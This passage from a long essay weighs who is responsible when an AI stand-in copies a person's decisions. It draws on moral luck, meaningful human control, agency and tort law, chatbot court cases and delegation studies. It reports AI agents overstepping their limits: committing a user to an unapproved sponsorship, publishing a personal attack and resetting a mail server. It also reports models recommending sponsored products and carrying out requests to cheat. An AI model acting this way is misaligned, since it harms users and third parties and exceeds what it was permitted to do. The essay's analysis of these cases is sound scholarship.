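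It also weakens the first premise of the argument from expressed values. Suppose the medic believes in treating the worst injured first and would be ashamed to learn that she favours her own unit. A system that copied her choices would favour her unit too, while one that copied the values she endorses would not. If the first system harmed someone because of this favouritism, the harm would come from a habit she disowns. On Frankfurt's account, it would not fully express her values, even though the system matched her choices perfectly.

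People could abuse this distinction by claiming that their bad habits are not really them. A landlord who has written letters refusing repairs for ten years may sincerely say that she cares about her tenants' safety, but the letters are strong evidence that she cares more about something else. A patient's fear of needles usually has no such record of deliberate decisions behind it.

### Whether "she would have done the same" can ground blame

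Someone might give up the claim that the ranking was the medic's and blame her simply because she would have made it. Michael Zimmerman's "Taking Luck Seriously" (2002) gives this view some support by comparing two assassins. George shoots his target dead. Georg is just as ready to kill but cannot shoot because a truck blocks his line of sight. Zimmerman holds that they are equally culpable, and that Georg is as culpable as people usually take murderers to be. The only difference, in his view, is that George is responsible for more things, including a death.

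This lets luck affect what people are to blame for, but not how much blame they deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* notes that some philosophers think this kind of luck is acceptable because it respects the spirit of the principle that moral assessment should depend on what people control. Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, also reject the idea that luck changes how blameworthy someone is.

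The medic's case is like Georg's, except that her absence abroad takes the place of the truck. If she would have put the man twelfth out of favouritism, Zimmerman's reasoning suggests that she is as culpable as if she had done so. But she would be equally culpable if the company had copied one of her colleagues instead, because on this account her blame comes from what she would freely have done, and the stand-in's ranking adds nothing to it. Every other medic who would have ranked the man twelfth for the same reason is just as culpable, so his family would have no special reason to be angry with her. Even if Zimmerman is right, then, her culpability does not make the ranking hers.

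There are also reasons to doubt it. Many decent people would probably have informed on a neighbour if they had lived under a sufficiently frightening dictatorship. If they are as culpable as real informers, almost everyone deserves blame for crimes they never came near committing. It's also hard to limit this reasoning to people's circumstances, because upbringing is a matter of luck too and affects what people would do. And there may not always be a fact about what someone would freely have chosen, since the medic might have looked at the man and made either choice.

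The philosophy blog post *moral luck vice and culpability* (2009) suggests a less drastic way to describe such cases, by judging character separately from culpability. A drunk driver who narrowly avoids an accident is just as bad a person as an identical driver who kills a pedestrian, but there is less to blame him for. Similarly, if the medic would have favoured her own soldiers, that counts against her character, whether or not a company ever copied her. But it does not mean that she did anything to the man for which the family could blame her.

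Zimmerman's distinction is more useful in the landlord's case because, unlike the medic, she did something. If a second landlord set up an identical agent that wrote an identical refusal, but her stair rail held, the two landlords would plausibly be equally culpable for automating their refusals. Only the first would also be responsible for a broken hip.

The company may use the same phrase as a defence and say that the man would have come twelfth anyway. But the medic was never going to be at the hospital. Without the system, the duty officer would have ranked the casualties himself. If he would have put the man fifth, the system moved the man down seven places, however closely it matched the medic.

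### Tracking her reasons without understanding them

Researchers on autonomous weapons and vehicles have a more exact way to ask how a person must be connected to a machine's decision. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, set out two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. A system is under meaningful human control only if it meets both:

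- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: its behaviour and possible effects are traceable to at least one person, among those who design or interact with it, who has a proper moral and technical understanding of it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a thermometer to explain tracking. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but doesn't move when only the humidity changes. In the same way, someone who takes every new job that pays more, and no others, is tracking money rather than interesting work.

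The company could run a better test than counting matches by giving its system the same thirty casualties twice and changing only the badge on one man's uniform. The system tracks membership of the medic's unit if he moves from twelfth to fifth, and medical need if he moves only when his breathing changes.

Even if the stand-in passes every such test and responds to exactly what the medic responds to, it could still fail the tracing condition. The medic knows triage, but she neither designed the system nor uses it. The company's engineers know the software but may know little about triage. The duty officer sees a list with a short explanation. If nobody who builds or uses the system understands both how it ranks people and why that might be unfair, then nobody has control over the ranking in the relevant sense, even though it reflects the medic's reasons.

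The stand-in may not fully meet the tracking condition either. The condition concerns the moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and for thirty injured people those are presumably how badly hurt they are and how much the surgeons could do for them. A stand-in that faithfully tracked the medic's loyalty to her unit would be responding to something that shouldn't affect the order of treatment at all. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say whose reasons count. Designing a stand-in around one person can lead people to assume that hers do.

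They also propose that a person's responsibility should be proportional to her ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, the medic has no responsibility, while the landlord has quite a lot because she can switch her agent off or limit the messages it answers. She may not know how the software works, but she probably understands enough to see what could go wrong.

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined, and it is fair to ask how much understanding is "proper". Nobody understands a large language model completely, but a small hospital could reasonably insist that one named person has seen the badge test results and can explain them to a family. That would largely meet the tracing condition, which the medic's agreement with the ranking would do nothing to meet.

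### What the harm reveals about the match

The examples so far specify whether the copied person would have decided the same way. After a real accident, people would have to estimate this, and they might well start from the maker's accuracy figure. That figure can be misleading because harmful decisions are not a random sample of a stand-in's decisions.

Suppose that a stand-in matches its person in 85% of decisions. Harm follows 5% of the decisions that match and 20% of those that do not, perhaps because the person is careful and the system goes wrong mostly in unusual cases. These figures are invented. Out of 2,000 decisions, they give:

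| | Decisions | Followed by harm |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1,700 | 85 |
| Not matching | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 2,000 | 145 |

The chance that a harmful decision was one the person would have made is

P(match | harm) = (0.85 × 0.05) / (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20) = 0.0425 / 0.0725 ≈ 0.59

Before anyone knew of the harm, the chance of a match was 85%. Once the harm is known, the chance falls to about 59%, because the harm is evidence against a match. A company that argued in its defense that its system agrees with the medic 85% of the time would be using the wrong number for the case in dispute.

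Harm can also be evidence that the system decided as the person would have. If she is careless, harm may follow the decisions she would have made more often than it follows the system's copying errors. The landlord refuses most repairs, so her agent's errors may usually consist of ordering repairs she would have refused, which rarely hurts anyone. If the two rates are swapped, so that harm follows 20% of matching decisions and 5% of the others, the chance of a match given harm rises to 340 / 355, or about 96%. With equal rates, it would stay at 85%. Harm therefore suggests a copying error only when such errors lead to harm more often than the person's own decisions do.

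Investigators can often get better evidence than these averages. They could give the medic the casualty notes, without telling her who died or what the system recommended, and ask her to rank all thirty. Her answer would still be imperfect evidence, because she would be ranking them in a quiet room with no casualties in front of her. The woman in Treatment cannot take such a test, so investigators would need to know how often the system errs in cases like hers and how often its errors lead to harm. The developers are best placed to have recorded both.

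## What agency law and tort law decide

A court hearing the injured tenant's claim could leave much of this evidence aside. To decide whether the landlord must pay for his broken hip, a judge would look mainly at what she had allowed her AI agent to do and how carefully she had supervised it. Whether she would have written the same letter herself would matter less. The rules come from agency law, which deals with people who act for others, and tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs such as negligence.

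### If the landlord had hired a clerk

Agency law developed around human representatives, so it helps to suppose first that the landlord had hired a clerk to answer her tenants. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out rules that US judges have established case by case. Courts treat it as authoritative, though it isn't itself law. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other person consents. The clerk would be an agent in this legal sense, which is narrower than the computing sense.

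The clerk has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the landlord has said or done, that she wants him to do it. He doesn't need an instruction for every step. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine someone who tells a legal agent to spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day. The agent could reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post had been unreliable lately. If he spent $150, he would probably have to pay the extra $50 himself.

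An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes he has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose the landlord tells her tenants to take all repairs to the clerk but privately forbids him to approve anything over £200. If he promises a tenant a £500 repair, the promise binds her, because the tenant could not have known about the limit. Hobbes made outsiders bear the risk that an agent would exceed his authority. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority, since it continues until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe the agent has authority. If Caryn Marjorie withdrew her permission from the first CarynAI, its dealings with users who could not have known this might still have bound her.

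The clerk owes the landlord duties in return. He must act for her benefit, stay within his authority, follow her lawful instructions and tell her things she would want to know. He can't buy supplies for $9,000, bill her for $10,000 and keep the difference.

For injuries, the most important rule is *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the clerk carelessly told the tenant that the rail could wait, the landlord would have to pay for the hip injury, however well she had trained him. She would not have to pay if he drove off to see a friend during working hours and hit a cyclist, because an employee acts outside the scope of employment when he follows an independent course of conduct without intending to serve any purpose of the employer. The rule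 covers only workers whose methods the employer controls or has a right to control. Someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result generally does not have to pay for harm caused by the contractor's careless methods.

### Why software is not a legal agent

The landlord's program cannot be a legal agent, because the definition requires a person. The Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Cripps, a UK law firm, reaches the same conclusion about AI systems that accept terms and conditions. The terms bind the user, even one who never saw them, as long as the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. If the program books a plumber at a poor price, the landlord probably has to pay it.

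For contracts, it often makes little difference whether a court calls the program an instrument or a legal agent. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, which would leave many contract results unchanged. Injuries are different because *respondeat superior* makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by an employee, and a program cannot legally commit a wrong. The tenant therefore has to show that the landlord herself was careless or that the program was a defective product, unless he can persuade a court to treat the program like an employee.

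This matters most in the boiler case, where the program's refusal was a copying error. Suppose the landlord had bought a well-tested program and read a sample of its letters every week. Despite these precautions, she would have to pay if a careless clerk had sent the refusal, but because a program sent it, she might owe nothing unless housing law makes her pay anyway. A landlord could reduce her legal risk by replacing her clerk with software, and it is hard to see why her tenants should be worse off as a result. This is probably the best argument for extending employers' liability to AI systems.

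### What courts have decided

The best-known decisions do not settle that question, but none of them accepts that the software itself could bear the responsibility.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim from a man who had relied on wrong fare information from the airline's chatbot when he booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was still just part of the airline's website (Low, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed the man a duty of care and negligently gave him untrue or misleading information, and that he lost money by relying on it. He received C$650.88 in damages (Thompson,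 *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

In 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm similarly held a medical practice liable for misleading commercial claims that its website chatbot made to consumers (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). The practice had argued that the chatbot was a third party.

A Chinese developer, however, won its case. Its chatbot had invented a university campus, insisted that the campus existed and promised to compensate a user if it was wrong. The user sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court found that an AI system cannot make legally binding promises by itself and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make any for the company. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

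These decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. Air Canada put a chatbot on its website to tell customers about its flights, and the man believed what it told him. By contrast, a user could hardly think a developer had authorised its chatbot to promise him money. For customer-service chatbots, *The Bot Gave Away the Store* likewise argues that the important question is what the business led customers to believe, rather than what it allowed the chatbot to do.

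*Amazon v. Perplexity* is closer to the landlord's case because it concerns a program that acts for individual users. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant shops on Amazon for its users (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August.

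Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The appeal judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the users, not Perplexity, were accessing its computers. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling, which sent the case back to the lower court, therefore stands.

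The judges treated the software's actions as its users' own, which at first seems bad for the landlord. But they ruled only on computer access and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the assistant's actions. In comments below McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who runs the blog, suggests that courts may now examine how much a provider does to help its users. A provider that does too much might become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows where courts would draw that line.

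### Whether agency law fits AI

*A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay by Ball, proposes that judges adapt agency law to AI case by case, because nobody could design a complete set of rules in advance. Users would be responsible for what an AI system did on their behalf, including any crimes, unless it went far outside its task. The user agreement, the user's prompts and perhaps the developer's own instructions would define the task. If someone asks a program to book a flight, an unsuitable booking is probably within the task, but kidnapping an airline boss's son to get tickets is not. For cases in between, Ball accepts that the answer depends on the circumstances, as it already does when courts judge human helpers, such as a hired mover who stops for packing tape and a lottery ticket and hits someone's car.

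In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, and they do not want to apply its rules directly to software. Engineers already work hard to make a program do what its user wants, but in an earlier paper Riedl and Desai argue that engineers have paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties. A disloyal shopping program, for example, might find an item for $425 but buy it for $450 because its developer has a deal with the seller. Third parties need to know whom they are dealing with. Technical limits can help with other problems. For instance, a bank's computers can reject any payment above a fixed sum, which may be more dependable than threatening an employee with dismissal.

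Critics think the differences are more fundamental. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026) point out that agency law assumes one principal and one agent. With an AI agent, the companies that train the model, host it and build the product all share control with the user, who cannot see or change most of what those companies do. They also doubt that programs can meet a legal agent's duties, citing tests in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

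They add that liability disciplines human agents because people have money, reputations and freedom to lose. A program has none of these, so making it liable would not improve its behaviour. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a persistent, largely hidden influence over a program even while it acts for its user. Present agency law has no good way to deal with them, but Lee wants to rework it rather than abandon it.

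The critics are right that nobody could usefully sue a program, but this matters less to the tenant, who wants to sue people. His bigger obstacle is that control is split, so he may not be able to prove which company's decision caused the refusal. But a court can hold the landlord liable, much as the Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its website, and let her pursue the developers. Cheong and colleagues themselves accept that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, and they suggest that courts might sometimes require a company that holds the evidence to show that it was not at fault.

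The comparison with a clerk also shows a weakness in fidelity as a goal. A clerk has to serve the landlord's interests, and imitating her does not always do that. If he realised that a loose rail could injure someone and lead to a lawsuit, he would have to warn her. A program that refused the repair as she would, without warning her, would fail in a clerk's duty even though it had copied her perfectly.

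### Tool use, joint planning and drift

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes sorting harms by how the person and the system shared the planning. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains shared action in terms of plans that fit together. Yao matches each pattern of shared planning with rules that courts already apply to people.

| Pattern | Who plans what | Existing rules | Likely result |
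|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controls each step | Product defects and warnings | The maker pays if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning, with the system acting | The person sets the goal and the system chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer may pay for dangerous means it failed to restrict; the user may pay if she controlled or approved them |
| Joint planning, with the person acting | The system recommends and the person carries it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional pays for failing to check; the developer may pay if the system concealed its uncertainty |
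| Autonomous drift | The system replaces the person's goal with another | Frolic and detour | The user does not pay; the developer is strictly liable for a defective design |

A frolic is an employee's substantial departure from the job for personal reasons, and a detour is a minor one. Employers normally pay for harm done on a detour but not on a frolic.

Courts would classify the step that caused the harm, using the system's log to answer four questions:

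- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the system's stated abilities and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting a third party, without the user's confirmation?

Yao applies this to the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao considers this joint planning because the sponsorship was a means to his goal. The developer may be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without asking him.

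The attack on Scott Shambaugh combines joint planning with drift. The owner of MJ Rathbun set a lawful goal and let the program choose the means. The program then drifted when it turned a rejection into a personal attack and published it without review. The owner's liability would depend on how much freedom he knowingly gave the program and whether he ignored warning signs.

The comparison with a frolic is loose, because an employee on a frolic is pursuing personal purposes and a program has none. Cheong and colleagues make a similar objection to applying *respondeat superior* at all. Courts have decided, for example, that drunkenness can fall within the scope of a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's, and such distinctions don't help with software.

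The contractor rule also has the awkward effect that a user who gives less attention to how the program works seems to owe less. Yao limits this by counting an informed decision to switch on an autonomous mode against the user. Missing logs could count against whoever controlled the logging. These changes are sensible, but Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against the outcomes of real cases.

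### The landlord's case under each rule

The program decides as the landlord would have in the stair rail case but not in the boiler case. Most of the legal results are the same in both cases.

| Rule | Stair rail | Boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority, if the program counted as a legal agent | Yes, because she gave it the job of answering repair requests | Probably yes, unless her past letters clearly ruled out such a refusal |
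| Apparent authority | Yes, because the tenant could reasonably take the reply as hers | The same |
| Employer's liability, if courts extended it to programs | She pays if a clerk who sent the refusal would have been careless | The same |
| Her own negligence | A strong claim, because she could foresee such refusals | Depends on how well she tested and supervised the program |
| Product liability | The developers may pay if the lack of a safeguard was a defect | The same, and the copying error may be another defect |
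| Yao's framework | Joint planning, so she and the developers may share the cost | Probably the same |

Employer's liability depends least on whether the program decided as the person would have. Cheong and colleagues note that a principal bears the consequences of decisions made within the scope of authority, even judgment calls she would not have made. The landlord gave the program the job of answering repair requests, and it was doing that job in both cases. If it had instead written to a tenant's employer and accused the tenant of theft, the landlord could argue that this was far outside its task. Her argument would be no weaker if she had often been tempted to write such a letter herself.

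The match is still useful as evidence of what she authorised. Actual authority depends on what a legal agent can reasonably believe the principal wants, and ten years of letters are a good guide to that. Under the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances change so much that a legal agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the landlord used to put off repairs because an inspector came every month. If the inspections have since stopped, a clerk should realise that her old letters no longer show what she wants.

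The match is also evidence of whether she took reasonable care. In the stair rail case, it counts against her because it made the refusal foreseeable. In the boiler case, she might be negligent if she knew that the program often departed from her judgment and still let it handle safety complaints.

The landlord is harder to compare to someone who hires an independent contractor because she supplied the letters. Heyneman told his program what he wanted but very little about how to get it. Giving a program a decade of examples of how to reply, as the landlord did, looks more like training an employee. But the developers might still share liability if they built in no safeguard for dangerous repairs. In California, neither she nor the developers could defend themselves simply by saying that the program acted on its own. Yao notes that a 2025 law, AB 316, removes that defence for anyone who developed,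 modified or used an AI system.

In Triage, the medic is not a principal, because she never agreed that anyone should act for her. She could be liable under a rule called estoppel only if she had carelessly or intentionally led others to believe that a transaction was on her account, or had known of their belief and not taken reasonable steps to correct them. She did neither. The hospital, however, would normally have to pay if its duty officer was negligent in following the ranking.

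In Treatment, the patient's loss of capacity would normally end a legal agent's authority unless she had signed a document keeping it in force. She could have appointed her daughter with such a document, but not the program.

### Paying and being to blame

A court can decide the tenant's claim without deciding whom he should blame. An employer pays for the mistakes of a clerk she trained well, and under strict liability a maker pays for a defective product even if it took care. These rules give injured people someone to claim from, and they encourage those who can reduce a risk to do so. Neither purpose requires showing that the person who pays behaved badly. Yao distinguishes the question of who pays, which can be settled through insurance, from the question of who is responsible and why. But the framework assigns responsibility to the party that had a legal duty to prevent the harm, so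 the tenant could not learn from it how much the landlord cared about his safety.

Unlike shares of blame, shares of damages must also add up to the total loss. If a court valued the injury at £60,000 and held the landlord 70% responsible and the developers 30%, she would owe £42,000 and they would owe £18,000. On Kiener's account of answerability, the landlord and the developers could each still owe the tenant an answer for the whole injury. An insurer could pay the landlord's £42,000, but it could not explain on her behalf why she left safety complaints to a program.

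People can also deserve blame without owing damages, like a careless surrogate with legal immunity or the second landlord, whose stair rail held. And if the first landlord's insurer settles out of court, the tenant may be paid without a court ever determining why nobody read his message.

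## How people assign blame, and what delegating does to the person who delegates

Even if the landlord's insurer pays for the broken hip, the tenant will probably still blame someone, perhaps not the person a court or a philosopher would pick. Psychologists and economists have studied how people assign blame after a machine has decided for someone, why people delegate decisions, and how responsible they feel afterwards. These studies can test the arguments about responsibility that depend on how people behave. Danaher's defence of delegation, for instance, assumes that handing over a tragic choice brings relief. The studies cannot show who is actually responsible, since most people can be wrong about that.

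### Whether resemblance makes people hand over decisions

In the Moment investigated whether medics delegate more readily to a system that decides as they would. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant answered test dilemmas and then reviewed decisions by three AI systems: one steered towards a profile close to the participant's own, one steered towards a distant profile, and one left unsteered. Participants rated their trust in each system but did not have to rely on any of them for a real patient.

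Trust rose only weakly with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Alignment predicted delegation more strongly. Each one-unit rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system by 2.75, which would move someone from a 50% chance of choosing it to about 73%. When participants had to choose between the aligned and unsteered systems, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

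That last figure shows which of the two systems participants preferred, not how willing they were to delegate, because a medic who would rather have made the decision herself still had to pick one. The participants were also judging systems that resembled them, whereas the duty officer in Triage relies on a copy of the medic. If he shares her loyalty to soldiers, he may trust her stand-in partly because it favors them, which is its worst fault.

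A pilot study from the same programme found a similar effect among people with no medical training. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave 263 civilians triage scenarios, then showed them a synthetic decision-maker that made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant. Some participants also saw explanations, and Smith and colleagues conclude that these helped most when the participant already agreed with the decision. Their statistics give little support for this, since the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between participants who agreed and those who disagreed.

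The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA in October 2025 at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* reports that researchers first measured medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and virtual reality, including how far they favoured people from a similar military background. The medics then reviewed the responses of a lead medic who either shared their priorities or did not, and decided whether they trusted that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

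Hiding this from the medics has an advantage, because their general opinion of AI might otherwise have masked the effect of resemblance. But it also means the trial cannot show whether they would delegate to something they knew was a machine. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported in April 2026 that analysis was continuing, and Dstl does not appear to have published results since.

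People may also care whether a system shares their reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and UK. They then presented eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. For each dilemma, the researchers worked out which option the participant's values favoured and offered three AI advisers:

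- one recommended that option and appealed to the participant's own values;
- one recommended it but appealed to the rival value;
- one appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite option.

When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite (40% of choices). This preference weakened when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks, and they moved towards the one that matched them on both counts. They also rejected all three advisers much more often when the adviser would act on their behalf (38% of choices) than when they would consult it (12%).

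The researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that supposedly opposed them. The rise in refusals does not depend on that inference, and it suggests that sharing someone's values is not enough to get their permission to act. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points to a likely reason. When an AI agent sends an email, its user has to judge both whether the email was correct and whether the agent should have sent anything at all. Even if the landlord's agent wrote exactly what she would have written, she might still wish it had asked her first.

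### Whether people delegate to shed responsibility

In 2017, after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a jump in fares. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can do so.

In one experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles that determined whether another participant received a bonus. Each person could either let their own answers count or delegate, some to another participant and others to a machine that performed exactly as well as the people in the room. The participants whose bonuses were at stake could then raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4.

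When the decider's own answers failed, those in the machine group added €0.85 on average. When the machine failed on the decider's behalf, they added €1.30, a statistically significant difference. In the group with human delegates, the figures were €0.73 and €0.83, which were not significantly different. This suggests that a machine makes a better scapegoat than a person, but only weakly, because finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other does not show that the two effects differ. The larger effect was also only 45 cents.

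Participants did not clearly take advantage of this leniency. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, so many were probably just trying to win the bonus for the other person.

In a much larger study, people did delegate more to machines. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a choice between two real donations, either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it to an AI or another participant, depending on their group. Those who delegated would never learn which charity received the money.

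In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with samples from Germany and the US, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people in every group kept the decision, but the AI was the more popular delegate in both experiments. This is surprising because earlier surveys had found that people dislike machines making moral decisions. Perhaps they dislike it less when the machine would relieve them of the decision.

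Hüholt and Szech think that shedding responsibility is part of the explanation. In the second experiment, some participants knew that the donation was only hypothetical. Participants delegated to the AI more often when real money was at stake (29.7%) than when it was not (25.9%), as one would expect if they were trying to shed responsibility. They delegated to a human less often when the choice was real (15.9%) than when it was hypothetical (20.7%), which the researchers had not predicted.

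The reasons participants gave seem to contradict this explanation. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would decide better and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility. But Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into a high opinion of the AI because it gives them a respectable reason to delegate. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its ability at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a person gave the AI the same rating in both cases.

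That is decent evidence of wishful thinking, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. But the shift is small, and even the higher rating is below the midpoint of the scale. The shift still matters for Treatment, where the daughter has far more reason to want relief than someone choosing between two good charities. If she finds the system's prediction convincing, she should ask whether she would have trusted it as much about a decision that did not frighten her.

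The donation study offered participants no personal gain. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, participants could keep some of the money. They divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could have ChatGPT tell the stranger the code needed to collect it. About 35% involved ChatGPT, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. But generous people were more likely to involve it than selfish ones, so prior selfishness probably doesn't explain the smaller gifts.

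How people instruct a machine also affects how honestly they behave. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people privately see ten die rolls and earn more money by reporting higher numbers. In their first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

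| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| The participant chose a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to spell out what they want. In the training condition, which is the most relevant to stand-ins, participants picked one of three sets of examples: one honest, one that always reported a six, and one that sometimes exaggerated. A company makes a similar choice when it decides whose past decisions to copy. It can get favouritism by choosing a medic who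 practises it, without anyone having to write that instruction down.

When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. But many of the human helpers refused, even though obeying would have earned them money. Of the four language models tested, three carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating and the fourth carried out 79%. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. An explicit ban at the end of the instructions reduced cheating most. If the landlord told a clerk to ignore safety complaints, she might also object or resign, but a program that imitates her has no conscience to stop it.

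### How responsible people feel afterwards

In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, people who delegated the donation decision rated their own responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves. The gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. Delegating may not have caused all of this difference, since people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

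Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Don't blame me* by assigning people to different amounts of choice. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions each time, but an AI support system could block some of them, so participants had six, four, two or only one to choose from. On the last flight, the drone crashed no matter what the participant did.

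Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and this option did not make participants with a single action feel that they were really choosing. The duty officer is in a similar position if the hospital gives him one ranking and no time to make another. He could refuse to follow it, but he might not feel that he has a choice.

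How responsible people feel is a poor guide to what they could have done. Participants with several options felt more responsible, even though none of the options would have prevented the final crash. A hospital could exploit this by giving the duty officer two rankings and no way to judge between them, so that he felt responsible for whichever he picked. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

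The results are less clear about whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the paper's summary, ratings of the AI did not change with the number of options, but the detailed results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) came closer to Triage by having people play doctors who allocated scarce hospital beds in a simulated pandemic. Participants worked with an AI agent that gave advice, took over some of the patients or, after receiving instructions, ranked all of them alone. They reported a lower moral burden when the agent worked alone, which supports Danaher's claim that machines can bring relief. But under the other two arrangements they felt more engaged, had more control and followed ethical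 guidelines better.

Delegating to a copy of oneself may also change how a person behaves. For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about AI clones that would post, reply or turn down invitations for them. The researchers built chatbots from six participants' own conversations, had three of each participant's friends talk to the clone, and then showed the participants what their clones had written. They found that users tended to behave more like their clones to avoid an awkward mismatch. This gives some support to the worry that a landlord might come to resemble her agent, but the interviews dealt mostly with imagined products, so they are weak evidence about years of use.

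### Whom observers blame

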